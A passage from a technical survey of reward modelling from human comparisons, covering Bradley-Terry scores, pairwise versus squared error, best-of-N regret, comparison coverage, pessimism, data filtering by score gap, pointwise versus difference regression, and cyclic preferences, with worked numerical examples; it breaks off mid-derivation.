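The theoretical guarantee for order consistency is weak. If a model agrees with the annotators in at least a share $1 - \delta\varepsilon$ of comparisons, it is guaranteed to rank at least a share $1 - 4\varepsilon - \delta - \kappa$ of pairs correctly, where $\kappa$ is the share of pairs on which annotators are not reliable enough. But no model can agree with annotators more often than the true order does. In the simulation with the least label noise, 5% of labels were wrong, so $\delta\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.05. The best guarantee that any choice of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ can then give is that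 11% of pairs are ranked correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

If annotators pick the better answer of a pair with probability $\xi$, a model that misranks the pair lowers its expected agreement with them on that pair by $2\xi - 1$. This is 0.9 when annotators are right 95% of the time and 0.1 when they are right 55% of the time. A model could therefore misrank a tenth of all pairs and lose only one percentage point of agreement, if annotators are right only 55% of the time on those pairs. Agreement with annotators thus depends little on how the model orders close answers. The logistic loss has a separate limitation, which is that it is insensitive to the size of large gaps.

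### Arguing from accurate scores

Some work uses only the direction in which errors shrink. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two output layers. One of them learns scores from comparisons, and the other learns to reproduce numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They argue that training both together lowers the squared error of the scores. To connect this with preferences, they state that

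$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p - p| \le \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the squared error of a score. The 1/4 is the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant. The $\sqrt2$ is right if the errors on the two answers are unrelated, but it is too small if they pull in opposite directions. With errors of +1 and −1, a true gap of −1 turns into a learned gap of 1, and the probability changes by 0.46, while the formula allows only 0.35. Replacing the right-hand side with half the root of the mean squared error makes the bound safe in every case.

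With that correction the argument is sound, because accurate scores imply accurate preference probabilities. The converse does not follow, and the experiments can't establish it because they measure ranking. With gemma-2b-it and 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised the comparison layer's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised the attribute layer's accuracy from 66.0% to 79.9%. These gains could occur without the scores moving closer to the true ratings. Numerical ratings contain information about zero points and units that comparisons lack, so they could plausibly fix the problem of scale if the raters use their scales consistently.

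### Pairwise error and squared error

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) compares two ways to measure a grader's errors. Squared error is the average of $(\hat r - r^*)^2$, where $\hat r$ is the grader's score and $r^*$ the true one. Pairwise error depends only on how the scores order the answers. It is the average penalty over two answers drawn independently from the language model. The penalty is 1 if the grader and the true scores favor opposite answers, 1/2 if exactly one of them rates the answers equally, and 0 otherwise.

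Neither the pairwise error nor the squared error bounds the other. A grader that multiplies every true score by 10 has no pairwise error, but its squared error is 81 times the average squared true score. Sriraman and Block show the opposite case by constructing a language model that writes excellent answers with probability $q$ and otherwise writes answers whose true scores lie in a tiny interval. A grader that adds a random error of $\pm\varepsilon$, slightly larger than that interval, to each score has a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, but its pairwise error is at least $(1-q)^2/4$. With $q = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the squared error is 0.0001 and the pairwise error is at least 16%. These mistakes are harmless by most standards because the misranked answers have nearly equal value.

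A more serious problem, which they prove, is that a small pairwise error cannot by itself bound regret in expected reward, the average true score lost by choosing less well than some better policy would. An example based on their construction shows why. Suppose a language model answers a question about a drug dose, and the grader rewards precision without checking whether the dose is correct.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Grader's score | True score |
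|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Precise and correct | 9% | 1 | $c$ |
| Precise but wrong | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The grader and the true scores give different preferences only when a pair contains exactly one precise but wrong answer. This happens in 1.98% of pairs, with a penalty of 1/2, so the pairwise error is 0.99%. In best-of-N sampling with a large $N$, the sample almost always includes precise answers, and the grader gives them all the same score. If the developer breaks ties at random, the user gets a wrong dose 10% of the time. The expected true score is $0.9c$, compared with $c$ for a policy that always gives the correct dose. The regret is therefore $0.1c$, which is 1 for $c = 10$ and 100 for $c = 1{,}000$, although the pairwise error is 0.99% in both cases. Sriraman and Block prove that every method of selecting answers by the grader's scores has a bad case of this kind.

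The construction needs true scores without an upper limit. If no answer could be worth more than 1, the regret in this example would be at most 0.1. But a wrong answer could do far more harm than a correct one does good. If a correct dose is worth 1 and a wrong one −1,000, the pairwise error rises only to 1.9%. A random answer then has an expected value of about −10, while best-of-N sampling with this grader has an expected value of about −99, because it makes a wrong dose ten times as likely.

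Sriraman and Block, by contrast, doubt that numerical rewards mean much when people only compare answers. They prefer to judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats one from the original language model. In the example with $c$, the win rate is 95.5% for always giving the correct dose and 90.5% for best-of-N sampling, whatever the value of $c$.

For win rates, a small pairwise error $\varepsilon_{pw}$ does guarantee a bound on the regret of best-of-N sampling. Up to a constant, the regret is at most $N\varepsilon_{pw}\log(1/\varepsilon_{pw})$ plus a term for how much the better policy relies on answers that the language model rarely writes. The factor $N$ appears because best-of-N sampling can make any answer at most $N$ times as likely. With a pairwise error of 0.0001 and a constant of 1, the first term is about 0.009 for $N = 10$ but 0.92 for $N = 1{,}000$, which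 makes the bound nearly useless. Also, a dangerous dose and a clumsy sentence each count as one lost comparison in a win rate, so the guarantee is reassuring only where all losses are about equally bad.

### The unknown scale

The unit of the scores is a further problem, and it remains even with unlimited data. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, ask what comparisons can reveal about a function that nobody can evaluate directly. They treat it as a cost to minimise, but the argument is the same for a score $r(z)$ to maximise, where $z$ could be the parameters of a language model. They assume that $z'$ beats $z$ with probability

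$$\tfrac12 + \Phi\big(r(z') - r(z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is a smooth function with $\Phi(-t) = -\Phi(t)$ and slope $\gamma$ at zero. For the standard Bradley-Terry model, $\Phi(t) = \sigma(t) - \tfrac12$ and $\gamma = 1/4$.

Differentiating this probability with respect to $z'$ at $z' = z$ gives $\gamma \nabla r(z)$, by the chain rule. Enough comparisons between nearby settings determine this vector, and therefore the direction in which the score rises fastest, but not $\gamma$. Doubling the score function and replacing $\Phi(t)$ with $\Phi(t/2)$ doubles the gradient of the score but leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

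Chen and colleagues note that score differences can be recovered if $\Phi$ is known. Reward modelling assumes that $\Phi$ is the standard sigmoid, but the unit of the scores then depends on how consistent the annotators are. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who chose the better answer with probability $\sigma(b\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in true score and $b$ ranged from 0.5 to 10. For two answers whose true scores differ by 1, a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data would learn a gap of 0.5 from the least consistent annotators and a gap of 10 from the most consistent.

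The scale matters even more in averages over many prompts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, adapted here to answer length, longer answers raise the true score by 3 on one prompt and lower it by 1 on another, so they help by 1 on average. If the effects were +1 and −3 instead, longer answers would hurt by 1 on average. In both cases, annotators who never make mistakes prefer the longer answer on the first prompt and the shorter one on the second, so their choices can't reveal whether longer answers are better on average.

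Noisy annotators can reveal how large a difference is, because they make more mistakes when it is small. This relies on Chen and colleagues' assumption that $\gamma$ is the same for every prompt. If annotators were four times as consistent on the second of two prompts, effects of +3 and −1 would look like +3 and −4, and the average would have the wrong sign. Such differences in consistency seem likely between, say, arithmetic and poetry.

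Learning from noisy comparisons also takes a lot of data, because comparisons between nearby settings have almost random outcomes and comparisons between distant ones no longer measure the local slope. Halving the error in the estimated vector takes 16 times as many comparisons, or 8 times as many if the score's second derivatives also change gradually. Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on these rates.

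### What each use of the scores requires

The safest use of the scores is to rank answers to the same prompt. The grader ranks a pair correctly if its prediction error is smaller than the distance between the true probability and one half. An error of 0.05 can't reverse any pair with a true score gap above about 0.2, and neither an inflated gap nor an unknown scale affects the order. But this condition applies to each pair separately, and an average error of 0.05 allows much larger errors on some pairs.

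Thresholds need accurate score gaps near the cut-off. Each prompt's scores include an unknown constant, so a sensible threshold compares an answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. A developer might keep answers that the grader gives at least a 75% chance of beating the reference, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. At that gap, the inverse sigmoid multiplies small errors in probability by only 5.3, so good probability predictions make this filter fairly dependable. A filter that required a gap of 6 would be much less dependable. A cut-off in score units also doesn't transfer to a grader trained on annotators with a different level of consistency.

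Averages across prompts can depend almost entirely on the score gaps that the training data determine least precisely. Suppose a developer compares two language models on ten prompts, and model A's answers score 0.5 higher than model B's on nine prompts and 6 lower on the tenth. The average gap is −0.15, so B seems better. If the grader had learned a gap of −4 instead of −6 on the tenth prompt, the average would be +0.05 and A would seem better, although the predicted probability on that prompt would differ by less than 0.016. Averaging the predicted probabilities gives A a win rate of 56% in both cases. This is more stable, but it doesn't reflect how bad the tenth answer was.

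In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength $\beta = 1$, a score gap of 6 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 400 and a gap of 8 by about 3,000, even though the two gaps fit the comparisons almost equally well. A developer can correct a wrong overall scale by adjusting $\beta$, but uneven errors are harder to correct. Raising $\beta$ to 4/3 would reduce the effect of an inflated gap of 8 to that of a gap of 6, but it would also reduce the effect of a correct gap of 1 to that of 0.75.

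## Which pairs must be compared for the scores to be reliable?

Even if every answer has a true score and annotators choose between answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, more comparisons may not improve the scores that matter. If annotators keep comparing the same kind of pair, the reward model learns the score difference for that kind of pair very accurately, while other differences stay unknown.

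### Coverage of directions

Zhu and colleagues analyse this problem for a linear scorer on fixed features. The true score of an answer is $\theta^{*\top}\phi$ and the learned score is $\hat\theta^\top\phi$. If the feature vectors of two answers differ by $z$, the learned gap is wrong by $(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top z$. A comparison therefore gives information about $\theta^*$ only in the direction of $z$. The comparison covariance summarises the directions in a dataset of $n$ pairs:

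$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

If $u$ is a unit vector, then $u^\top \Sigma u$ is the average squared component of the feature differences along $u$. It is zero if no pair differs in that direction.

The maximum-likelihood scorer is the one that minimises the pairwise logistic loss over the allowed parameters. Leaving out a small regularisation term, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

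$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2MB} + e^{-2MB}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $C$ is a universal constant, and $\gamma$ is the lower bound on the curvature when every feature vector has length at most $M$ and $\theta$ has length at most $B$. (The printed lemma has $MB$ in the exponents, but its proof gives $2MB$.) The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the learned gaps on the compared pairs.

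The bound worsens exponentially as the allowed range of scores grows. The factor $1/\gamma$ is 9.5 for $MB = 1$ and 405 for $MB = 3$, so the same guarantee takes about 1,800 times as many comparisons at the wider range. The bound is a worst case because the proof treats every pair as if its score gap were as large as the limits allow.

For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the error in the gap is at most the bound above multiplied by

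$$\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}.$$

Suppose answers have two features, tone and accuracy. In 99% of the compared pairs the answers differ by 1 in tone only, and in the other 1% they differ by 1 in accuracy only. The factor is then about 1 for a new pair that differs by 1 in tone and 10 for one that differs by 1 in accuracy, so if the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs is 0.05, the weight on accuracy could be wrong by 0.5. This error would barely show up on held-out pairs from the same source, because only 1% of them differ in accuracy.

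The same idea applies when each answer has its own free score, but reliability then depends on which answers are compared with each other. Luo and colleagues require the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison covariance to stay above a fixed positive number. This eigenvalue is zero if the answers fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, and their bound on the squared score error is inversely proportional to it. For ten answers, with the same number of comparisons for each pair used, the eigenvalue is 0.22 if annotators compare every answer with every other, 0.11 if they compare one answer with each of the other nine, and 0.011 if they compare the answers in a chain. The last two designs both use nine pairs, but the chain's bound is about ten times as large because errors accumulate between its ends.

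### One comparison in ten thousand

Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the maximum-likelihood scorer keeps choosing badly however much data it gets. The feature vectors are

$$\phi(a_1) = (1,1,0), \quad \phi(a_2) = (1,0,0), \quad \phi(a_3) = (0,0,0), \quad \phi(a_4) = (0,1,0),$$

and the true parameters are $\theta^* = (-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. The third feature is always zero, so it has no effect on the scores. The best answer is $a_4$, with a true score of 0.1.

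Annotators compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in $n - 1$ of the $n$ comparisons and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the remaining one. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, their comparisons determine $\theta_2$. For $n = 10{,}000$, the standard error of $\hat\theta_2$ is about 0.02. The estimate of $\theta_1$ depends entirely on the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

The true scores of $a_2$ and $a_3$ are −1 and 0, so $a_2$ wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. If it does, the maximum-likelihood scorer has the largest $\theta_1$ that the parameter limits allow, about 1.36 with $B = 2$. The table shows the result in this case for $n = 10{,}000$.

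| Answer | Comparisons it appears in | True score | Learned score | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 9,999 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.4 |
| $a_2$ | 10,000 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.5 |
| $a_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The scorer picks $a_1$ 27% of the time, and the true score of $a_1$ is 1.0 below that of $a_4$. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27, and more comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ cannot reduce it. Zhu and colleagues prove a more conservative lower bound of 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

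Counting how often each answer appears is a misleading way to check coverage here. Although $a_2$ appears in every comparison, its score relative to $a_3$ and $a_4$ depends on a single label. The gap between $a_3$ and $a_4$ is accurate even without any comparison involving $a_4$, because these two answers differ in the same feature as $a_1$ and $a_2$.

A few well-chosen comparisons would fix the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest next comparing the pair with the largest $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ (with a small regularisation term added to $\Sigma$). In the example, this means comparing $a_1$ or $a_2$ with $a_3$ or $a_4$. After 25 comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$, the chance that the worse answer has won most of them is below 1%.

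### What pessimism does

If no more comparisons are available, a developer can choose by the lowest plausible score instead of the most likely one. Zhu and colleagues call this pessimism. They take all parameter vectors within the error bound around $\hat\theta$, and for a single prompt the pessimistic score of an answer is its lowest score over that set:

$$\hat\theta^\top(\phi - v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\phi - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - v)}.$$

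Here $f$ is the error bound and $v$ is the feature vector of a reference answer. The reference is needed because comparisons only give information about differences between scores, so the uncertainty about a single answer's score can be unbounded even when its gap to another answer is estimated accurately. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. When there are several prompts, they apply the penalty to the average features of the answers that a policy would choose.

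The last column of the table uses $a_3$ as the reference and a range of three standard errors around $\hat\theta_2$. One label cannot rule out any permitted value of $\theta_1$, so the lowest plausible scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are far below zero, and the pessimistic scorer picks $a_4$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the lowest plausible score of $a_4$ would be about −0.09, and the scorer would pick $a_3$ instead, losing only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic scorer's loss in this example shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

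The general argument is short. Suppose the true parameters lie in the plausible set.

1. The true score of the chosen answer is at least its lowest plausible score.
2. That score is at least the lowest plausible score of the best answer, because otherwise the scorer would have picked the best answer.
3. The lowest plausible score of the best answer is below its true score by at most twice the penalty.

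The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best answer. The comparisons have to cover the difference between the best answer and the reference, but they don't have to cover the bad answers.

Pessimism can fail when the best answer is the unfamiliar one. If the true $\theta_1$ were 1 instead of −1, $a_1$ would be the best answer, with a score of 1.1. The pessimistic scorer would still pick $a_4$ and fall 1.0 short of the best score, even if $a_2$ won its only comparison with $a_3$. The maximum-likelihood scorer would pick $a_1$ 73% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on pessimism's rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, but their proof covers only problems in which the data represent the best answer well.

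For a neural network, the set of plausible parameters is too complicated to search directly. Zhu and colleagues regard InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model as a practical form of pessimism. The penalty is only a rough substitute, because the starting model may often produce answers in directions that annotators rarely compared. Their error bound for nonlinear scores also includes a term that grows with the curvature of the score as a function of the parameters. This term does not vanish as $n$ grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

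### Evenly matched pairs or clear winners?

Besides directions, a developer has to choose how far apart the true scores of the two answers in each pair should be. Two answers are evenly matched if their true scores are nearly equal. Evenly matched answers can still be far apart in the network's representation, such as a short answer and a detailed one that are equally good.

The case for evenly matched pairs comes from the curvature of the loss. In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, the matrix of second derivatives is

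$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(d_i)\big(1 - \sigma(d_i)\big)\, z_i z_i^\top,$$

which is the comparison covariance with each pair weighted by its curvature. A pair with a gap of zero gets about 100 times the weight of one with a gap of 6. For two pairs with the same $z$, the more evenly matched one therefore gives more information.

However, a larger gap usually comes with a larger $z$. Suppose only one feature varies and its true weight is 1. The gap then equals the difference in that feature.

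| Score gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Information about the weight per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.09 |

A comparison is most informative at a gap of 2.4, where it gives as much information as five comparisons at a gap of 6 or more than seven at a gap of 0.5. A pair can be even more informative if two large differences cancel. For example, if one answer is 6 units more accurate but its tone is bad enough to reduce the gap to zero, the comparison gives 9 units of information about the weight on accuracy, provided that other pairs have established the weight on tone.

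Luo and colleagues emphasise clear preferences instead. Their margin condition limits how often the best answer to a prompt has a close rival. For any rival, the share of prompts on which the best answer wins with probability at most $\tfrac12 + t$ must be no more than

$$c\, t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

for a constant $c$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Values near 0 impose almost no restriction, and values near 1 mean that almost every prompt has a clear winner. If $E^2$ is the mean squared error of the scores, the regret from always choosing the top-scoring answer is then at most a constant times

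$$(E^2)^{1/(3 - 2\alpha)}.$$

For $E^2 = 0.001$ and a constant of 1, this is 0.1 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, 0.03 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

The proof splits the prompts by whether the best answer leads by more than a cut-off $\eta$. When the lead is smaller, a wrong choice loses at most $\eta$, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. When the lead is larger, a wrong choice requires a score error of at least about $\eta$, which can happen on only a share of prompts proportional to $E^2/\eta^2$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the bounds on the loss from the two groups gives the result.

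The condition describes the prompts and the available answers, not the pairs that annotators compared. Deleting evenly matched pairs from the training data would not make the condition true, because users would still send prompts with several equally good answers. The paper's experiment with nearly random labels does not support deleting these pairs either, because it assigned such labels regardless of the true gap between the two answers. A nearly random label is misleading when one answer is clearly better, but it correctly indicates a small gap when the answers are evenly matched.

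### Filtering by score gap

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend deleting pairs with small score gaps. They train a reward model on all the data, sort the pairs by the gap between the scores it gives the two answers, and train a second reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained policies against the second reward models and asked GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with the answers annotators had preferred. The table gives win rates in percent, with the best subset size for each method.

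| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset | Share kept in large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

The large-gap subsets beat the best random ones by 6 to 9 points. Each win rate comes from 512 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gains are probably real. However, picking the best subset size after seeing the results somewhat inflates all these figures.

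Lin and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They compare the loss from one recorded label with the expected loss over many labels. If the recorded winner has a gap of $d$ and a preference probability of $p = \sigma(d)$, the two losses differ in size by $(1 - p)\,d$. Their formula for the mean squared difference multiplies the average of $(1-p)^2$ by the average of $d^2$, as if the two were unrelated. For a dataset in which half the gaps are 0 and half are 4, the formula gives 1.0, but the correct average is 0.003. An evenly matched pair contributes no error, because both possible labels have the same loss. The largest error occurs at a gap of about 1.3.

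A likelier explanation is that the filter removes bad labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the dataset's labels 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained only on small-gap pairs were also less than 50% accurate. If the two responses in these pairs were merely about equally good, the labels would be close to random, and agreement should be about 50% or slightly higher. A small learned gap can also mean that a pair's label contradicts the pattern in the other pairs, so that training on those pairs pushes the gap one way and training on its own label pushes it the other. GPT-4 may also weigh helpfulness against harmlessness differently from the annotators.

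The filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as models trained on random subsets. Their "calibrated accuracy" was higher, but this measure is the average of $\sigma(d)$ on the test pairs, so it also depends on the size of the model's gaps. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly has a calibrated accuracy of 59% if all its gaps have size 1 and 68% if they all have size 3. Larger gaps also weaken the drift penalty in reinforcement learning, which could explain part of the higher win rates. Comparing policies that have drifted equally far from the starting model would test this.

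### Exact gaps or correct choices

Much of the disagreement is resolved once the developer says whether the scores must give exact gaps between answers or only identify the better one. If two answers have a true gap of 2, three comparisons give the right majority 96% of the time. If the gap is 0.2, reaching 95% takes about 270 comparisons, and choosing the worse answer lowers the true score by only 0.2. A developer who just wants good answers from best-of-N sampling can therefore avoid the largest mistakes with few comparisons by using pairs with large gaps.

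Very clear pairs are poor for estimating exact score gaps. The bound of Luo and colleagues on the squared score error is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature over the range of true scores. Raising the largest gap from 2 to 6 makes the bound 43 times as large through this factor alone. Their paper thus supports both sides of the dispute, because clear preferences reduce the regret from a given score error but make a small score error harder to guarantee. A developer who wants to set thresholds or train a policy also needs pairs with moderate gaps, since the inverse sigmoid magnifies errors at large gaps.

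For either aim, the filter in Lin and colleagues' method still has a problem. It uses the first model's gaps, which may be small because the model hasn't learned a distinction that any annotator would see, such as one decisive error in a program. Deleting all such pairs removes a direction from the comparison covariance, so the second model cannot learn that direction.

Labeling each pair several times would better show which pairs are evenly matched, but it is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a preference probability near one half to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 97 labels per pair. Roughly separating evenly matched pairs from lopsided ones takes far fewer, since five annotators will all agree 77% of the time if one answer wins with probability 0.95, but only 6% of the time if the pair is evenly matched.

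### Ratings or differences between ratings?

Sometimes a developer has numerical ratings of several answers to each prompt and can choose whether to form pairs at all. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare two ways to fit a score function $f$ to such data. Pointwise regression minimises the squared error of each rating, $(f(x,a) - r)^2$. Difference regression takes two answers $a$ and $a'$ to the same prompt and minimises

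$$\big[\big(f(x,a) - f(x,a')\big) - (r - r')\big]^2.$$

The true score is assumed to be $f^*(x,a) + b^*(x)$. The model can represent $f^*$, but $b^*$ may be any function of the prompt, such as a rater's tendency to give high marks on easy questions. Subtracting one rating from another for the same prompt cancels $b^*$.

Suppose each extra paragraph adds 1 to an answer's true score, and raters add 3 to every answer on an easy prompt. The easy prompt has answers of one and two paragraphs, rated 4 and 5. A hard prompt has answers of three and four paragraphs, rated 3 and 4. A straight line fitted to all four ratings has a slope of −0.2, so the model scores shorter answers higher. Comparing answers within each prompt cancels the added 3 and gives the correct slope of 1.

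Lee and colleagues measure the squared error after subtracting each prompt's average, so only differences between answers count. There are $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ answers each, and $N = N_x N_a$ ratings in total. Suppose the model has to choose among $J$ candidate functions whose values never exceed $S$ in size, while ratings can be as large as $R$ and have noise variance $\sigma^2$. Up to constants, the bounds are

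$$\text{pointwise:} \quad 2\varepsilon_{\text{fit}} + \left(\frac{S^2 + SR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{J}{\delta},$$

$$\text{difference:} \quad \left(\frac{S^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + SR}{N}\right)\log\frac{J}{\delta}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate can achieve on the true scores, which include $b^*$. More data cannot reduce this term, but differencing removes it. Differencing also divides the term containing the size of the ratings by $N$ instead of $N_x$. With 1,000 prompts, 100 answers each, $S = 1$, $R = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a logarithm equal to 10, the pointwise bound is $2\varepsilon_{\text{fit}} + 0.11$ and the difference bound is 0.011. More answers per prompt cannot lower the difference bound below 0.01 in this example, because the term $S^2/N_x$ depends only on the number of prompts.

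For linear scorers, differencing can be worse. If $b^*$ is zero and the model fits the true scores exactly, the bounds become, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{pointwise:} \quad \frac{\sigma^2 k}{N} + \frac{R^2 \alpha_0^2\, k}{N^2}, \qquad \text{difference:} \quad \frac{\sigma^2 k_C}{N} + \frac{R^2 \alpha_C^2\, k_C}{N^2}.$$

The number $k_C \le k$ counts the directions in which answers to the same prompt differ. The constant $\alpha_0$ measures how unevenly the features are spread, and $\alpha_C$ measures the same for their within-prompt differences. These constants are large if some direction appears in only a few answers or pairs. If $b^*$ is not zero, the pointwise bound also contains $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ and related terms, while the difference bound stays the same.

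In one of their examples, the score is $w$ for an ordinary answer and $2w$ for an answer with some rare quality. Suppose 1% of answers have the quality, 5,000 prompts have two answers each, and the noise in each rating has variance 1. Only about 99 prompts have one answer with the quality and one without, so difference regression estimates $w$ with a standard error of 0.14. Pointwise regression uses all 10,000 ratings and has a standard error of 0.01. But if raters add 0.5 to every rating, the pointwise estimate is wrong by about 0.49, while the difference estimate is unaffected. Adding an intercept to the model would correct that error but raise the standard error of pointwise regression to 0.10, removing most of its advantage.

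Their simulations show the same trade-off. With 200 prompts, eight answers each and no prompt-specific error, pointwise regression had lower regret than difference regression in all eight simulated problems, at every nonzero frequency of informative pairs they tested. When only 2% of answers came from the less common side of the feature that determined the true score, difference regression became better once the prompt-specific error was large enough.

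Lee and colleagues also tested linear scorers on real text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models rated them. The researchers trained on 800 prompts, tested on the other 200, and varied the number of rated answers per training prompt from 2 to 512. With 64 or more answers per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512, regret was lower by 9.7% and 13.0% for two Skywork reward models and by 24.0% for ArmoRM. Although 512 answers form 130,816 pairs per prompt, using every pair does not take much computation, because subtracting the average error for each prompt gives the same loss without listing the pairs.

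These results don't carry over directly to ordinary reward-model training, which uses a logistic pairwise loss instead of the squared loss used here. The squared loss has the same curvature whatever the score gap, and numerical ratings, unlike binary labels, show how large a difference is even when the winner is obvious. Lee and colleagues leave open whether a similar trade-off holds for the logistic loss.

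## What does the model learn when no single score fits the preferences?

Good coverage makes the scores reliable only if true scores exist. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If people's choices break this rule, no set of scores reproduces all the preference probabilities. Training then finds the scores that fit the compared pairs best on average. Even with unlimited data, those scores depend on how often each pair was compared.

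### Cycles and mixed annotators

A cycle is the clearest example of preferences that no single score fits. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. A 90% win rate corresponds to a score gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to sum to 6.6, but for any real scores they sum to zero.

Annotators can produce a cycle together even if each of them has a consistent ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally common annotators, who rank the answers C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A 90% cycle can't arise this way, because each consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The three win rates therefore sum to at most 2, whereas three rates of 90% sum to 2.7. A cycle that strong requires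 individuals whose own preferences are circular, and researchers have long debated whether people have such preferences. The 90% figure keeps the arithmetic below simple, but the same reversals occur with a two-thirds cycle and smaller gaps.

Mixed annotators can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without a cycle. Suppose half the annotators care about politeness and score A two points above B and B two points above C, while the other half are indifferent. Overall, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, so each gap is about 0.8 points. Under Bradley-Terry, A should then beat C 83% of the time, but the actual rate is 74%.

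In general, there are too few scores to fit all the preferences. Ten answers have 45 pairwise win rates but only nine independent score gaps. A network with limited features has even less freedom, so it can be misspecified when true scores do exist.

### What the best compromise preserves

Suppose the two answers in each pair are independent draws from a distribution $\pi$, and the model can give every answer any score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the true probability that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $z$. The expected loss is convex in the scores, so its minimum is where all its derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to the score of $y$ is zero when

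$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[P(y \succ z) - \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = 0.$$

The sum is the average difference between the true and predicted win rates of $y$, weighted by how often each opponent appears. Training therefore makes each answer's predicted average win rate against $\pi$ match its true average, but the individual predictions can all be wrong as long as their errors cancel. Since the predicted average rises with $r(y)$, the fitted scores rank the answers by average win rate. Social choice theorists call this average the Borda score, after a voting rule that elects the candidate with the highest score.

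Munos and colleagues use this condition to prove that the compromise depends on the sampling distribution. They show that if the best Bradley-Terry scores for some $\pi$ give the wrong probability for a pair $y, y'$, then some other distribution over the same answers gives best scores with a different gap between $y$ and $y'$.

The proof builds the new distribution by halving the probability of every answer except $y'$ and giving the remainder to $y'$. The old scores matched the average win rate of $y$ under $\pi$, but they are wrong about how often $y$ beats $y'$. The new average gives that matchup more weight, so the old scores no longer match it and the best scores must change. As printed, this argument shows only that the gap between $y$ and some answer changes, not necessarily $y'$. The full claim follows from a more extreme distribution in which almost all draws are $y$ or $y'$, in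 equal numbers, because the fitted probability for that pair then approaches the true one, which the old scores missed.

### One cycle, several rankings

In the 90% cycle, first suppose that a developer samples A and B equally often and C almost never. The terms for C nearly vanish from the condition for A, which becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\big[0.9 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\big] = 0,$$

so A scores $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ above B. The condition for C is

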